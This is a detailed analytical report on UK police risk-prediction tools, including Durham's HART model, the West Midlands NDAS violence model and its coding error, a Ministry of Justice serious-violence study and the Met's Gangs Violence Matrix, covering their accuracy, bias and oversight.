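Grading every case as moderate risk would have been right 48% of the time. The university called the 2013 test independent, and it used data that were new to the model, but Geoffrey Barnes, who built HART, supervised the thesis.

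Urwin argues that recorded violence and sexual offences were rising and that the model became more cautious in response, but a fixed model cannot respond to offences that happen after it makes its forecasts. HART also became less cautious in one important respect. It wrongly graded 2.2 people high for every serious offender it failed to grade high, down from 2.8. Cases that it graded moderate but that led to a serious offence more than doubled as a share of all cases, from 2.25% to 4.88%. The thesis puts that increase at 54% because it divides by the new figure instead of the old one.

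ITPro reported that HART's high-risk forecasts were right 88% of the time. That matches the share of high-risk forecasts that were followed by any offence (2,420 of 2,752). Only 34% were followed by a serious offence.

### HART against the custody officers

For seven weeks in autumn 2016, officers predicted whether Durham police would arrest each of 888 adult suspects again within two years, and whether any of the offences would be serious. Their predictions matched HART's grade 56% of the time. Grades given out at random in the same proportions would have matched 45% of the time. HART graded 134 suspects high and officers graded 57 high, but only 14 suspects were in both groups. Officers graded 64% of suspects moderate, and Urwin suggests they may have feared being badly wrong at either extreme.

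*Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports Barnes's preliminary findings on people arrested between September 2016 and October 2017. HART's forecasts were right in 53.8% of cases and the officers' in 52.2%. The gap was wider for forecasts of low risk, where HART was right 79% of the time and the officers 67%.

Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* calls HART's 53.8% accuracy no better than flipping a coin. With three grades, random guessing would be right about a third of the time. But if the mix of outcomes was similar to that in 2013, HART was only about six percentage points more accurate than grading everyone moderate.

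Thompson also reports that HART "successfully predicted" 89.8% of those who returned to custody for a serious offence, and that officers predicted 81.2%. Officers graded 6% of suspects high in autumn 2016, and about 12% of cases in 2013 led to a serious offence. At those rates, officers could have graded at most about half of the serious reoffenders high. The 89.8% and 81.2% probably use a looser definition of success, as the 88% did.

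### Postcodes and Mosaic

Two of the 34 predictors, the first half of the suspect's postcode and a code from Mosaic, described where the suspect lived. Mosaic, a product of the credit-checking company Experian, sorts households and postcodes into 66 types. Big Brother Watch's *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* (2018) reported that the types included "Disconnected Youth" and "Asian Heritage", and that Experian drew on benefits, exam results, names linked to ethnicity and the ratio of gardens to buildings. Durham had paid £25,913 for the system.

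HART used only the code, so a suspect's neighbourhood group could change a vote but the group's insulting label could not. Critics objected that a marketing profile of a suspect's neighbourhood was being used to help decide whether the suspect faced prosecution. Fair Trials also quotes the developers' 2017 paper, in which they warned that the postcode predictor risked a feedback loop. HART could cause one only if the force used HART's forecasts to direct patrols, and there is no evidence that it did.

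According to the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions*, the developers told MPs that living in a given postcode had "no direct impact on the result" because the model combined it with all the other predictors. The postcode could still have had a large effect in combination with them. The developers could have measured this effect by changing only the postcode in each suspect's record and counting how many grades changed. Urwin found that grades differed significantly between postcodes, but people in different places also had different criminal records, so that result does not isolate the effect of the postcode.

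Urwin suggested that racial bias might matter less in Durham because 97% of the people arrested there were white. That also makes bias harder to detect, because the other 3% would be about 450 cases in the 2013 test, too few to compare error rates precisely.

The developers said in 2017 that they aimed to remove one of the two location predictors, which the WIRED UK article identifies as the postcode. Big Brother Watch (2019) learned that the force had dropped the other, Mosaic, less than three weeks after the April 2018 exposé. If both accounts are right, HART lost both predictors. Experian also changed its labels, renaming "Asian Heritage" to "Large Family Living", but Big Brother Watch considered the change cosmetic.

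Removing a predictor can leave much of its effect in place. Suppose two men each commit ten thefts. One lives on a heavily patrolled estate and police arrest him five times, while the other lives in a quiet village and police arrest him twice. A tree with no postcode can still separate the estate from the village by splitting on "more than three previous arrests". It can also do so using the number of intelligence reports or the age at first recorded offence. As Kent and colleagues note, a complex model such as HART can relearn an attribute from the remaining predictors. The outcome HART predicts, a new arrest, also depends partly on where police patrol. Removing a predictor may also lower accuracy while leaving much of the bias.

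### The ALGO-CARE checklist

The project also produced ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police algorithms. Oswald and Urwin (2017) put it to MPs in *Written evidence to Commons Science and Technology Committee inquiry into algorithms*, and Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*. The name stands for advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. Each heading has questions, such as whether an officer keeps discretion, whether the force can justify its rate of false positives, and how the force tells people that it used an algorithm.

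HART does fairly well on human oversight, because officers could overrule it. Urwin told MPs in December 2017 that they did, but could not say how often. HART does worse on explanation. Oswald and colleagues count more than 4.2 million decision points in the model, or about 8,000 per tree. The force could trace one suspect's path through every tree, but a list of 509 paths would hardly help the suspect understand why the grade was high. Fair Trials says it is unclear whether suspects ever learned that an algorithm had influenced their case.

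The force refused to publish the code but offered to show it to an "algorithmic regulator", though Britain had no such body. The checklist sets no pass mark, and two of its four authors, Urwin and Barnes, had led or built HART. But the four proposed that forces should use unproven tools only for a limited time and under controls, and should not use algorithms for some decisions, such as those affecting the right to life.

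### Why Durham stopped

In 2017 the police inspectorate thought that wider use of Durham's technology was "likely to be cost effective", according to UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making*. Thompson reports that Durham stopped using it in September 2020 because of "the resources required to constantly refine and refresh the model" under proper ethical and legal oversight. Fair Trials and Kent and colleagues both give 2021. The September 2020 date is more precise and comes with the force's explanation, while 2021 may only be the end of the period that Fair Trials asked about.

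By then the force had assessed 12,200 people, some of them several times. A high grade was given in 3,292 assessments. Fair Trials counts these as 3,292 people who were probably prosecuted as a result, but officers could not see the earliest grades. The force has not said how many suspects it sent to Checkpoint or prosecuted after an assessment.

The force's reason is plausible. HART's accuracy was 68.5% on the data used to build it, 62.8% on arrests from 2013 and 53.8% on arrests from 2016 and 2017, although the last group may have differed in other ways. Keeping it current would have meant rebuilding it repeatedly, always from arrests at least two years old, because the builders had to wait to see who reoffended. Rebuilding would have been harder if Checkpoint had stopped moderate-risk people from reoffending, because the new data would have recorded them as low risk. The next version of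 HART could then have graded similar suspects low and excluded them from Checkpoint.

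## Predicting serious violence: the West Midlands model and the Ministry of Justice study

Durham's tool graded people whom police had just arrested, and about one in eight cases was followed by a serious offence within two years. The National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a Home Office programme led by West Midlands Police, tried to do something much harder, which was to find people in police records who had never committed serious violence but would soon do so with a gun or a knife.

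### Looking for first-time offenders

NDAS aimed to build analytical tools once and share them among UK forces. Its founding partners were West Midlands Police, seven other forces and the National Crime Agency. *National Data Analytics Solution* (Tite and Dhensa, 2021) lists seven tools, including one to predict which police employees would take long-term sick leave. The Home Office gave the programme another £5 million in July 2019 (Thompson, 2019, *Force given another £5 million to test predictive policing technology*).

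The most contentious tool was the Most Serious Violence model. West Midlands Police's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2019), a paper for the force's data ethics committee, describes how it worked. The model was meant to predict whether someone would be charged with a most serious violence offence involving a gun or knife within the next 24 months, having had no such offence before. It would give a risk score to everyone known to the police, using data from four forces.

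The model used three kinds of predictor. Some counted events in a person's past, such as offences, mentions in intelligence reports and the number of times the person had been a victim of crime. Others were scores from software that rated, from zero to one, how closely free text resembled writing about guns or knives. The rest measured how closely a person was connected to people police had already charged with serious violence. The team left out ethnicity, gender and location.

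The team tried several methods and chose a random forest, the method Durham used, because it gave the highest precision. They trained the model on data from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016. They reported that, of every 100 people the model flagged as high risk, 54 in the West Midlands and 74 in West Yorkshire went on to commit the predicted offence. In November 2019 the force told the committee that the model was nearly ready for use and that inaccurate forecasts would have "minimal impact on individual rights".

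### How the fault got through

By March 2020 the team had found a coding error that invalidated those results. West Midlands Police's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2020), an update for the committee that July, states that the true precision was "significantly lower" than 54% and 74%. Futurism, summarising a WIRED investigation from August 2020, put it at under 20% for gun or knife violence. It also quoted the programme's own conclusion that the available data could not identify people before their first such offence "with any degree of precision".

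The July paper describes the error only as a flaw in the code. A hypothetical example shows how a mistake in assembling the data can pass the kinds of test the team ran.

Suppose the training data has a cut-off date of 1 January 2012. Events before that date should count as predictors, and any serious violence in the two years after it should count as the outcome. On 20 December 2011 Ryan stabs someone. Police arrest him that night, and an officer files a report about the knife. Prosecutors charge him on 10 January 2012. If the programmer dates offences by the charge, the stabbing counts as a future event, while the arrest and the knife report count as past ones. The model learns that a recent arrest and a knife report strongly predict a first violent offence, because they are records of that same offence.

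The team then tests the model on later years, using people who were not in the training data. This is a good check for whether the model has memorised its training cases or whether offending has changed, but it does not detect the mistake with dates. The same program prepares the test data and makes the same mistake, so the false pattern appears there too.

A reviewer from the company that was building NDAS, who had not worked on the project, recommended a more even mix of offenders and non-offenders in the training data, other types of model, and a better choice of the number of predictors. None of these changes would correct a wrong date. A forensic psychologist assessed whether the predictors made clinical sense, but a knife report shortly before a stabbing would make sense even if its date was wrong. The ethics committee received the precision figures in answer to a question on the ALGO-CARE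 checklist, which had come out of the Durham project, but the checklist cannot show whether such figures are correct.

A precision figure also depends on who is in the test sample. The team trained the model on data in which one person in ten had the outcome, and may have measured precision on a similar sample. If so, a result of 54% would fall to about 17% in a population where the true rate was 1.9%.

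Checking 20 correctly flagged people, and comparing the date of each record with the date of the offence, could have caught an error like the one in Ryan's case. A trial on live data would also have exposed it, because records of a stabbing do not exist before it happens. The NDAS team found its error before any force used the scores. Otherwise, officers would have gone looking for people using scores whose reported precision was several times too high.

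### Why rare events defeat precision

After correcting the error, the team tested five versions of the outcome. It tried dropping the requirements that the offence be the person's first, that it involve a weapon, and that the weapon be a gun or knife. Precision improved markedly when all three were dropped, probably mainly because many more people meet the looser definition, so a flagged person is more likely to be one of them.

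Suppose one person in 1,000 will commit the offence, and a model flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it would flag 80 of the 100 future offenders and 4,995 of the other 99,900 people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who go on to offend, would be 80 out of 5,075, or about 1.6%. Catching all 100 offenders would raise precision only to about 2%. To reach 50% while still catching 80 offenders, the model could wrongly flag at most 80 of the 99,900, or about one in 1,250.

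The table applies the same invented model to the base rates of three real projects.

| Predicted event | Base rate | Correct flags per 100,000 | Wrong flags per 100,000 | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented rare offence | 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Most serious violence of any kind, NDAS | 1.9% | 1,520 | 4,905 | 24% |
| Serious violence within nine years, Ministry of Justice | 4.2% | 3,360 | 4,790 | 41% |
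| Serious offence within two years of arrest, Durham | 12% | 9,600 | 4,400 | 69% |

The looser definition made the model less useful for prevention because the model now picked out people likely to be violent again as well as those with no violence on record. The force acknowledged that many of the highest scorers had already had a lot of contact with police. It also suggested identifying a larger "elevated risk" group, giving the example of a group of 2,000 that would include at least 600 people who committed serious violence within two years. But about 7,600 of the roughly 400,000 people in the data (1.9%) committed serious violence, so a list that found only 600 would miss about 92% of them.

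The force proposed combining the model with lists officers already drew up. Project Guardian, its operation against knife crime, would have selected 65 people in one month of historical data. Of these, 24 (37%) committed serious violence within two years, eight of them with a knife. The model rated 29 of the 65 as elevated risk, and 13 of those (45%) committed serious violence, six with a knife.

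The other 36 people on Guardian's list included 11 who committed serious violence (31%). The apparent improvement could easily be due to chance, given the size of the gap and how small both groups are. If officers had concentrated on the 29, they would have passed over those 11. The force called the results preliminary and said it would have to run the models several more times. It added that being on the model's list would not by itself justify police action.

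### The ethics committee

The West Midlands data ethics committee began work in 2019 and advises the chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner. Its members come from universities, industry, public bodies, charities and policing, and it has met at least quarterly, according to *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)*, a study that drew on 26 interviews. Marion Oswald, one of the four people who developed ALGO-CARE, chaired the committee at the time of the NDAS model and also sat on the programme's own governance group.

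Before each meeting, the force submits a paper on each project. Members question the data scientists and then vote on their advice. They can recommend approving the project as it stands or with minor or major amendments, ask for more information, or advise the force to reject it. The commissioner publishes the papers and minutes, which is why far more is known about West Midlands models than about those of most forces.

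In March 2020 the committee asked for more information about the violence model. One member called the coding error a "stark reminder" of the risk that police might impose sanctions on young people with no reasonable basis for predicting that they would offend. The committee also wanted the team to consider why the model had failed before starting another, and whether police data could support predictions of violence at all. In its replies, which the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner published that May, the force welcomed the comments about the limits of AI and said that the team was turning the model into a tool to support existing decisions.

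Four months later, committee members felt they were repeating themselves. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020), one member said the project seemed to be "pushed forward no matter what", and several others agreed. The committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. It said the team had not shown that the model improved on existing decisions, justified its level of accuracy, or explained how the force would protect young people from unfair or coercive treatment.

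The vote was advisory. The chief constable and the commissioner had committed to respond openly to the committee's recommendations, but not to follow them. The committee could not order an outside test or inspect the code on its own authority, and the force had turned down a member's suggestion that it seek legal advice from outside its legal department. In July 2020 the committee asked to see the legal advice and data protection impact assessment for every project. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2022) shows that the committee later noted, for two projects, that it would have been useful to receive them.

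The committee also had difficulty following up its advice. At that March 2022 meeting, a member asked when the committee could be confident that a force team had acted on its ethical advice. Two years later, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) recorded concerns about whether senior officers understood the limitations of a tool for mapping violent crime. A colleague assured members that the chief superintendent responsible had been briefed.

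Nick Dale, the superintendent who presented the violence model, told the committee in July 2020 that it would not go ahead without members considering it, and the force did pause it. The committee may deserve much of the credit for the pause, but the team had already said that the model was not ready, and the corrected precision gave the force a reason to stop regardless of the committee's view. The team found and reported the coding error itself.

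The committee was more favourable to an NDAS tool that searched intelligence logs for signs of modern slavery, and the force continued developing it. Tite and Dhensa reported that the software had found 15,000 relevant logs that nobody had labelled as such. An analyst can check whether a log describes modern slavery by reading it, but must wait two years to check a prediction of violence.

### What replaced the violence model

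In November 2021 the team brought the committee a new dashboard for violent crime. West Midlands Police's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022) says that the force had paused the earlier model because it involved predictive analytics, and that the dashboard contained no predictive modelling.

The dashboard would still sort named people by their involvement in violence. Anyone with a violent crime on record in the chosen period counted as "involved", and the top 10% by harm score counted as "high harm". The score gave more weight to recent offences. A third category, "connected", covered people who had never been suspects in a violent crime but were suspects or offenders in some other crime and had a direct link to someone who had recently been a suspect in a violent one.

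Officers could use such a list to decide whom to visit, as they could a prediction. A man suspected of shoplifting could appear as connected to violent crime because his cousin was recently a suspect in a stabbing. The category makes no forecast, so nobody could use precision or recall to discover that it was a poor guide to future violence. The force intended to put a reminder on the first screen that the tool should support officers' decisions, not replace them.

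NDAS had hoped to use a single national dataset but had to obtain data separately from each force, which was slow and expensive. The Home Office funded the programme one year at a time. At the March 2022 meeting, its superintendent said the funding would end on 31 March and the Home Office would commit no more to data analytics until it was certain what each project was delivering. West Midlands Police later released a redacted data protection impact assessment for NDAS in reply to an information request. But the force had never held an equality impact assessment, the usual written check on how a policy affects different groups, according to its *Data Protection Impact Assessments*.

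West Midlands Police's *Serious Violence Precursors* (2023) describes a new project to identify events in police data that precede a person's involvement in serious violence, excluding domestic abuse. A chief superintendent requested the project in April 2023, partly to help the force meet its legal duty to work with other services to prevent serious violence.

### The Ministry of Justice study

In 2021 the then prime minister asked the Ministry of Justice whether better data sharing with police would help the Probation Service judge which people under its supervision might commit serious violence. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

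The public first heard of the work in April 2025 as a murder predictor. ZME Science's *UK is testing a murder prediction tool and it's seriously alarming* called it the "homicide prediction project" and said it had reportedly used data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. Setchi and colleagues confirm that a Guardian article of 8 April about a tool to identify "people most likely to kill" was about their research. Their research included 274,811 people, which is within the reported range.

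The predicted outcome was a conviction for any offence that caused death or serious harm, apart from sexual offences and certain others, such as causing death by dangerous driving. England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year, but the researchers estimate that courts convict people of more than 4,600 homicides or similar violent offences.

Everyone in the study had a conviction and a full probation risk assessment before 1 January 2015. The researchers then looked for convictions for serious violence over the next nine years. They chose this long period to raise the base rate, which came to 4.2%, or about 11,500 people. The long period helps the statistics but makes the score harder to use, because it predicts violence over nine years and a probation officer may supervise someone for only one.

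The researchers excluded people who died, were deported, or spent 90% or more of the nine years in custody. As written, the custody rule would remove a man who committed a murder in March 2015 and stayed in prison from then on. The rule therefore leaves out some of the people who offended most seriously and soonest, the ones a probation officer would most want to identify.

The data came from six sources: the probation case system, probation risk assessments, prison records, the Police National Computer (which holds convictions and cautions from across the country), and the local records of Greater Manchester Police and West Midlands Police. After processing, the data had more than 1,500 variables. The researchers compared three kinds of model. Logistic regression, which the Probation Service's existing tool uses, adds up weighted predictors. XGBoost, which the West Midlands offender-management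 model uses, builds decision trees. An explainable boosting machine also builds trees, but keeps a separate curve for each predictor and for a few pairs of predictors, so people can see what each contributes to a score.

The three models performed almost equally well. With 40 predictors for men, the explainable boosting machine had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.139, compared with 0.137 for logistic regression and 0.140 for XGBoost. This measure averages precision over all levels of recall, and a model with no predictive skill would score the base rate, 0.045. All three did better than the existing tool, and the researchers recommended the explainable model. The table gives the explainable model's results at a threshold consistent with the existing tool's. The last row is calculated from the base rates.

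| Measure | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committed serious violence (base rate) | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.139 | 0.072 |
| Precision on data used to build the model | 20.0% | 8.9% |
| Precision on unseen data | 18.0% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy on unseen data | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 95.5% | 98.1% |

Four out of five flagged men were not later convicted of serious violence. According to the study, a flag was right about one time in 15 for women, but only one time in 22 on unseen data. The results for women in the unseen data are also inconsistent. They imply that 4.5% of the flagged women and 3.7% of the others committed serious violence, although the rate among all women was supposed to be 1.9%.

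The study does not report recall, but it can be estimated from the figures for the data used to build the men's model. Of every 10,000 men, about 450 committed serious violence. The model flagged roughly 370, 73 of them correctly, so it identified about one in six of the offenders.

The best new predictor for men was violence in prison, especially against staff. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. Mental health data helped little. No health variable was among the top 100 predictors for men, though psychological problems ranked eighth for women. The researchers could not tell whether this was because mental health is only weakly linked to violence or because the data, much of it self-reported, was poor.

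### Was the model fair?

The researchers used age and sex as predictors and built separate models for men and women. They left out addresses and the locations of offences, and used ethnicity only to check for bias. After controlling for differences in base rates and in variables such as age, they found no differences in false positive rates beyond the margin of error between Asian, Black, Mixed, White and Other groups.

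A group with a higher recorded rate of violence will usually have more false positives. The study's adjustment treats these as explained, even if the recorded rate is higher partly because police detect more of that group's violence. The study does not give each group's unadjusted false positive rate, so readers cannot see how much more often innocent people in one group would have been flagged.

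The researchers also checked whether any predictor was strongly correlated with ethnicity and found that none was. But several weakly correlated predictors can reveal ethnicity in combination, and checking them one at a time would miss this.

### Did local police records help?

The researchers originally set out to test whether police data would improve probation's predictions, and they found no improvement. The two forces' records added 244 variables, including dropped charges, incidents that led to no charge, and police warning flags. Adding these to the existing model, for the people the records covered, did not increase the area under the precision-recall curve.

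The result is weak evidence because the local records covered only about 8% of the people in the study, or around 23,000. Perhaps 1,000 of them committed serious violence, too few to detect a small gain. The forces had deleted many older records under national retention rules. The researchers also left out data attached to addresses, such as domestic abuse callouts, for ethical reasons and because they lacked resources. These data might have given the model new information.

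A model for men that used only local police data did about as well as one that used all six sources, although its margin of error was much wider. The data included too few women to build a local-only model for them. The most useful local variables mostly described criminal history, which the Police National Computer already holds, so the researchers think the local records largely repeated information the model already had from there.

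They nevertheless encouraged forces to develop their own tools, pooling data to get larger samples. They suggested limiting these tools to people with convictions, because records about other people depend more on officers' judgement and can reinforce bias. By contrast, West Midlands Police had planned the year before to extend its harm score to suspects who had not been charged.

### The critics and the ministry's reply

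Critics called the project chilling, dystopian and unscientific, according to ZME Science. "Unscientific" is hard to defend as a description of the published study, in which the researchers tested their models on people whose data they had not used to build them and reported mostly modest results. They also say that nobody can predict such offences with high certainty. A model that wrongly flags four men for every one it flags correctly would still be a poor basis for restricting anyone's freedom.

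Another objection concerns the interventions that follow a flag. RUSI's *Can AI spot a killer?* (2025), which reproduces a comment to the Telegraph, says there is no evidence that "these interventions are effective", or that they do no harm. The Ministry of Justice study cannot answer this, because it measured only how well models predict. A better ranking could prevent some violence if supervision helps the people who receive it, but if supervision does nothing or makes matters worse, the ranking only changes who receives it.

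The ministry replied that this was research, that it had not built an operational tool, and that the report recommended no immediate change to existing practice. That is accurate, but the report does recommend including prison behaviour in future predictors and considering the new type of model for the next generation of tools. The Probation Service already scores people for serious violence using a tool with around 40 variables. The scores inform court reports and supervision decisions, so objections to predicting serious violence apply to current practice too.

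The researchers also interviewed 12 senior probation officers. Many said that up-to-date police information mattered more for managing people than for predicting offences. Weekly updates on arrests, domestic callouts and incidents involving weapons would be extremely valuable to them, and some areas already receive these.

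## London: the police list of suspected gang members

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) spent more than a decade sharing police information with other public bodies through a list of suspected gang members called the Gangs Violence Matrix. Each person on it had a score and a red, amber or green grade. Officers chose the names, and software calculated the scores by adding up points, without machine learning.

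### Getting onto the list

The Met set up the Matrix after the riots of August 2011, which ministers blamed on gangs, and was using it by early 2012. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws*, no later review, including the Met's own, could confirm that gangs were responsible for the riots.

The Metropolitan Police explained on their website that, to add someone to the list, officers needed "reliable intelligence from more than one source" that the person belonged to a gang. The sources could be police, partner agencies or people in the community. The force defined a gang as a fairly durable, mostly street-based group of young people who see themselves, and are seen by others, as a distinct group, and who engage in "a range of criminal activity and violence". Members did not have to be violent themselves to be listed.

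Requiring two sources guards against a single bad report only if the sources are independent. Suppose Kieran, an invented 17-year-old, grew up on the same estate as two men on the list. An officer stops a car carrying Kieran and one of the men, and writes down Kieran's name. A youth worker mentions at a meeting that Kieran spends time with the other man. Officers now have two sources, but both show only who his friends are. Oliver Feeley-Sprague, who worked on Amnesty International's research into the list, told Computer Weekly that someone could be named in a police report for being in a car that police stopped, and that police treated such reports as sufficient grounds for listing people.

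People gained points for violence and weapons offences, and for intelligence that they had access to weapons or were involved in gang violence. They could also gain points for being at risk of gang violence. The colours therefore put the danger that offenders posed and the danger that victims faced on the same scale. The Met refused to tell Computer Weekly how many points each item was worth, or how it allowed for weak intelligence.

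Officers used the grades to decide whom to deal with first, with red for the people they thought most dangerous. The Met also discussed people on the list at local meetings with councils, probation and other services, which could offer mentoring, training or a new home. It published no rule linking a colour to a particular response, and some of the worst consequences came from being on the list, whatever the grade.

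Kieran would score zero and be rated green. A zero meant that police had no charge or intelligence linking the person to violence in the past two years. Amnesty found that 40% of the people on the list had a score of zero. The force's operating model, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) quoted, required people to "reach the set threshold scores" as well as meet the definition, so either the threshold was zero or officers were ignoring it. There was an argument for including some people who scored zero, since the Matrix was also meant to protect young people whom gangs might exploit or attack.

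If a score of zero does not take someone off the list, good behaviour alone will not either. Kieran would have to wait for an officer to review his name and decide that the intelligence was out of date. Meanwhile, officers who stopped him because he was on the list might find him with the same friends and file another report.

### Who was on it

The list peaked at 3,881 names in August 2017. The table uses October figures from the *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022) by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees the Met.

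| | 2013 | 2017 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People on the list | 3,331 | 3,783 | 2,012 |
| Average age | 20.8 | 22.2 | 23.3 |
| Under 18 | 18.8% | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| Black African-Caribbean | 78% | 78% | 80% |
| Red | 6.5% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Amber | 40.0% | 31.2% | 29.0% |
| Green | 53.5% | 63.8% | 65.4% |
| In custody | 28.5% | 32.2% | 37.0% |

Almost everyone on the list was male. In March 2019 the force began reviewing everybody graded green, and by 2021 there were about 770 fewer green names than in 2018. The share graded green hardly changed, because the number of red and amber names had fallen just as fast. Some people graded red or amber had probably become green as their offences aged. In 2021, 69% of those in custody were green, perhaps because people in prison have few chances to commit the street violence that adds points. A green grade could therefore mean that a person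 had never been violent or was in prison for violence.

MOPAC also modelled which facts about a person predicted being on the list. Offending history mattered most, particularly robbery, repeat offending and offending in groups, but age and sex were also important. Ethnicity had a smaller but statistically significant effect, so differences in recorded offending did not fully explain why so many people on the list were Black. Among suspects and victims in cases where police had recorded a threat to someone's life, about 74% were Black males, much closer to the 80% on the list. But there were few such cases, and they came disproportionately from certain boroughs. Both analyses rely on police records, which may be biased.

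### How the list travelled

Each of London's 32 boroughs had its own version of the list and handled it differently. Feeley-Sprague said that one borough emailed its list to everyone due to attend a meeting, while another only projected it onto a screen. The Met shared information from the Matrix with councils, housing associations, schools, jobcentres, prosecutors and the border agency.

The Justice Gap quotes a housing officer who called eviction notices for people on the list "a routine tactic". It also reports that police warned schools that a pupil was a "gang nominal", the force's term for a person on the Matrix. Some people learned they were on it only when an employer turned them down or a council threatened to evict them.

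Sharing the list made its errors harder to catch. When a woman wrongly appeared on the most-wanted list in the force Marciniak studied, a chief inspector checked her records and removed her. A housing officer who received Kieran's name, colour and supposed gang had no police records to check. Amnesty found that 75% of the people on the Matrix had been victims of violence, and the ICO found that the list did not always distinguish victims from offenders, so a landlord could mistake a boy who had been stabbed for an attacker.

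The list was shared more widely than corrections to it. The Met said it had removed more than 4,000 names since 2012, but each removal made every older copy wrong. According to StopWatch, a group that campaigns for fair policing, even the police kept people who had been removed from the Matrix on informal lists of "gang associates".

The worst known leak began in Newham, in east London. According to UKAuthority's *ICO fines Newham Council for Gangs Matrix data breach*, on 26 January 2017 a council employee emailed 44 people a redacted and an unredacted copy of the local list, which the Met had sent to the council. The recipients included the council's youth offending team and a voluntary agency. The unredacted copy gave the home addresses, dates of birth and alleged gangs of 203 people, and stated whether each was a prolific firearms offender or knife carrier.

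Between May and September that year, rival gang members obtained photographs of the list through Snapchat. Some people on it became victims of violence, though BBC News' *Newham Council fined £145,000 over gangs list leak* reports that investigators could not say whether the leak had caused any of the attacks. The council did not report the breach to the ICO, which fined it in April 2019 and said the risks "should have been obvious". The 44 recipients did not all need the addresses of all 203 young people, though most had a professional reason to discuss some of them.

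### The regulator's notice and the mayor's review

The ICO, the data protection regulator, started investigating the Matrix in October 2017 after Amnesty raised concerns. In November 2018 it issued an enforcement notice, an order to comply with the law. In the ICO's *Information Commissioner's investigation into the Metropolitan Police Service's Gangs Matrix* (2018), the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, accepted that the list had a valid purpose but said boroughs used it in ways that broke both data protection law and the Met's own rules.

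The notice described "blanket" sharing of data without agreements on how recipients could use it, and a lack of central control. The ICO found no evidence that the Met had ever considered the effect on privacy or equality, although the list had existed for more than six years and nearly nine in ten people on it were from ethnic minorities. It gave the Met six months to separate victims from offenders, delete the informal lists, encrypt the data, review all sharing and carry out a data protection impact assessment. It did not order the Met to close the list.

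A month later the mayor published his own review, based on data about more than 7,000 people who had been on the Matrix. OnLondon's *Metropolitan Police recommended to 'comprehensively overhaul' its Gangs Matrix database* quotes its conclusion that the share of young Black males on the list was "disproportionate to their likelihood of criminality and victimisation". The reviewers still considered such a list necessary for reducing violent crime. They made nine recommendations, including a thorough reappraisal of people with a green grade or a zero score, and wanted the overhaul finished by the end of 2019.

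The Met removed 374 people from the Gangs Matrix, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was satisfied that the force had complied with the enforcement notice, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice*. The force still said that the Matrix was compatible with the Human Rights Act.

### Did listing people reduce violence?

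The Met concluded that the Matrix "saves lives", mainly on the basis of the mayor's analysis of those 7,000 people. Their convictions, cautions and warnings rose before they joined the list, fell sharply while they were on it, and kept falling, but more slowly, after they left. Violent offences followed the same pattern. The people listed also became victims less often while on the list, and the improvement was greater after they left.

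A fall like this can happen even if police do nothing. Suppose each of 1,000 young men has a 20% chance of a conviction or caution in any year, whatever happened the year before. Police put the 200 who had one this year on a list. About 40 of them will have one next year, so the number with a conviction or caution falls by about 80%. Real offenders differ from one another and some persist, so the true fall would be smaller. But some fall is still likely, because police tend to notice people when their offending is at its worst.

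Prison also lowers the figures. At the October counts from 2013 to 2021, between 28% and 42% of the people on the list were in custody, where they could hardly be convicted of new street violence. The force deserves some credit if the list helped it catch them. The gains after people left the list are harder to attribute to it, and fit better with men growing out of crime or officers removing names once a person's life had calmed down.

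The Met's account of the analysis includes no comparison group, and no controlled study of the Matrix is publicly known. Researchers could have compared people on the list with similar people whom officers had left off, or boroughs whose lists changed differently. Islington's average list grew from 70 names in 2013 to 185 in 2021, while 27 of the 32 boroughs cut theirs. A comparison of boroughs would have had to allow for the possibility that those with worsening violence might add more names.

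From 2019 to 2021 the list shrank by 27%, and recorded knife crime in London fell by 32%. The pandemic makes this a poor test of the list's effect, but there was no obvious surge in stabbings after police removed hundreds of people. Gun crime was the force's best argument for focusing on gangs. In 2021 police linked gangs to 81% of shootings in which someone was hit, but to only 15% of knife injuries to under-25s outside domestic abuse.

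### The settlement

Awate Suleiman, a musician, asked the Met in 2019 whether he was on the Matrix. The Canary reports that the Met told him he was not, but only in December 2021, after he had threatened legal action. In February 2022 the human rights group Liberty began a legal challenge on behalf of Suleiman and UNJUST UK, an organisation that campaigns against discriminatory policing.

The Met settled in November 2022, days before the hearing. According to Liberty's *Met to overhaul 'racist' Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022), the force admitted that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully, that the Matrix breached the right to a private and family life, and that Black people were disproportionately represented on it. The force agreed to remove most of the people on the list and to tell anyone who asked whether they were listed, what information it had shared about them,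 and with whom.

By then the Metropolitan Police had removed more than 1,100 people, nearly two-thirds of the list, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. People rated green had made up about the same share of the list the year before. The force still called such tools "essential in protecting the public" in its 2022 announcement, *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues*.

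The ICO had earlier approved only the changes its notice required, so the Met could satisfy the regulator and still concede later that the list breached human rights. The case settled, so no judge ruled on which features of the Matrix were unlawful, and other forces with similar lists have no judgment to follow.

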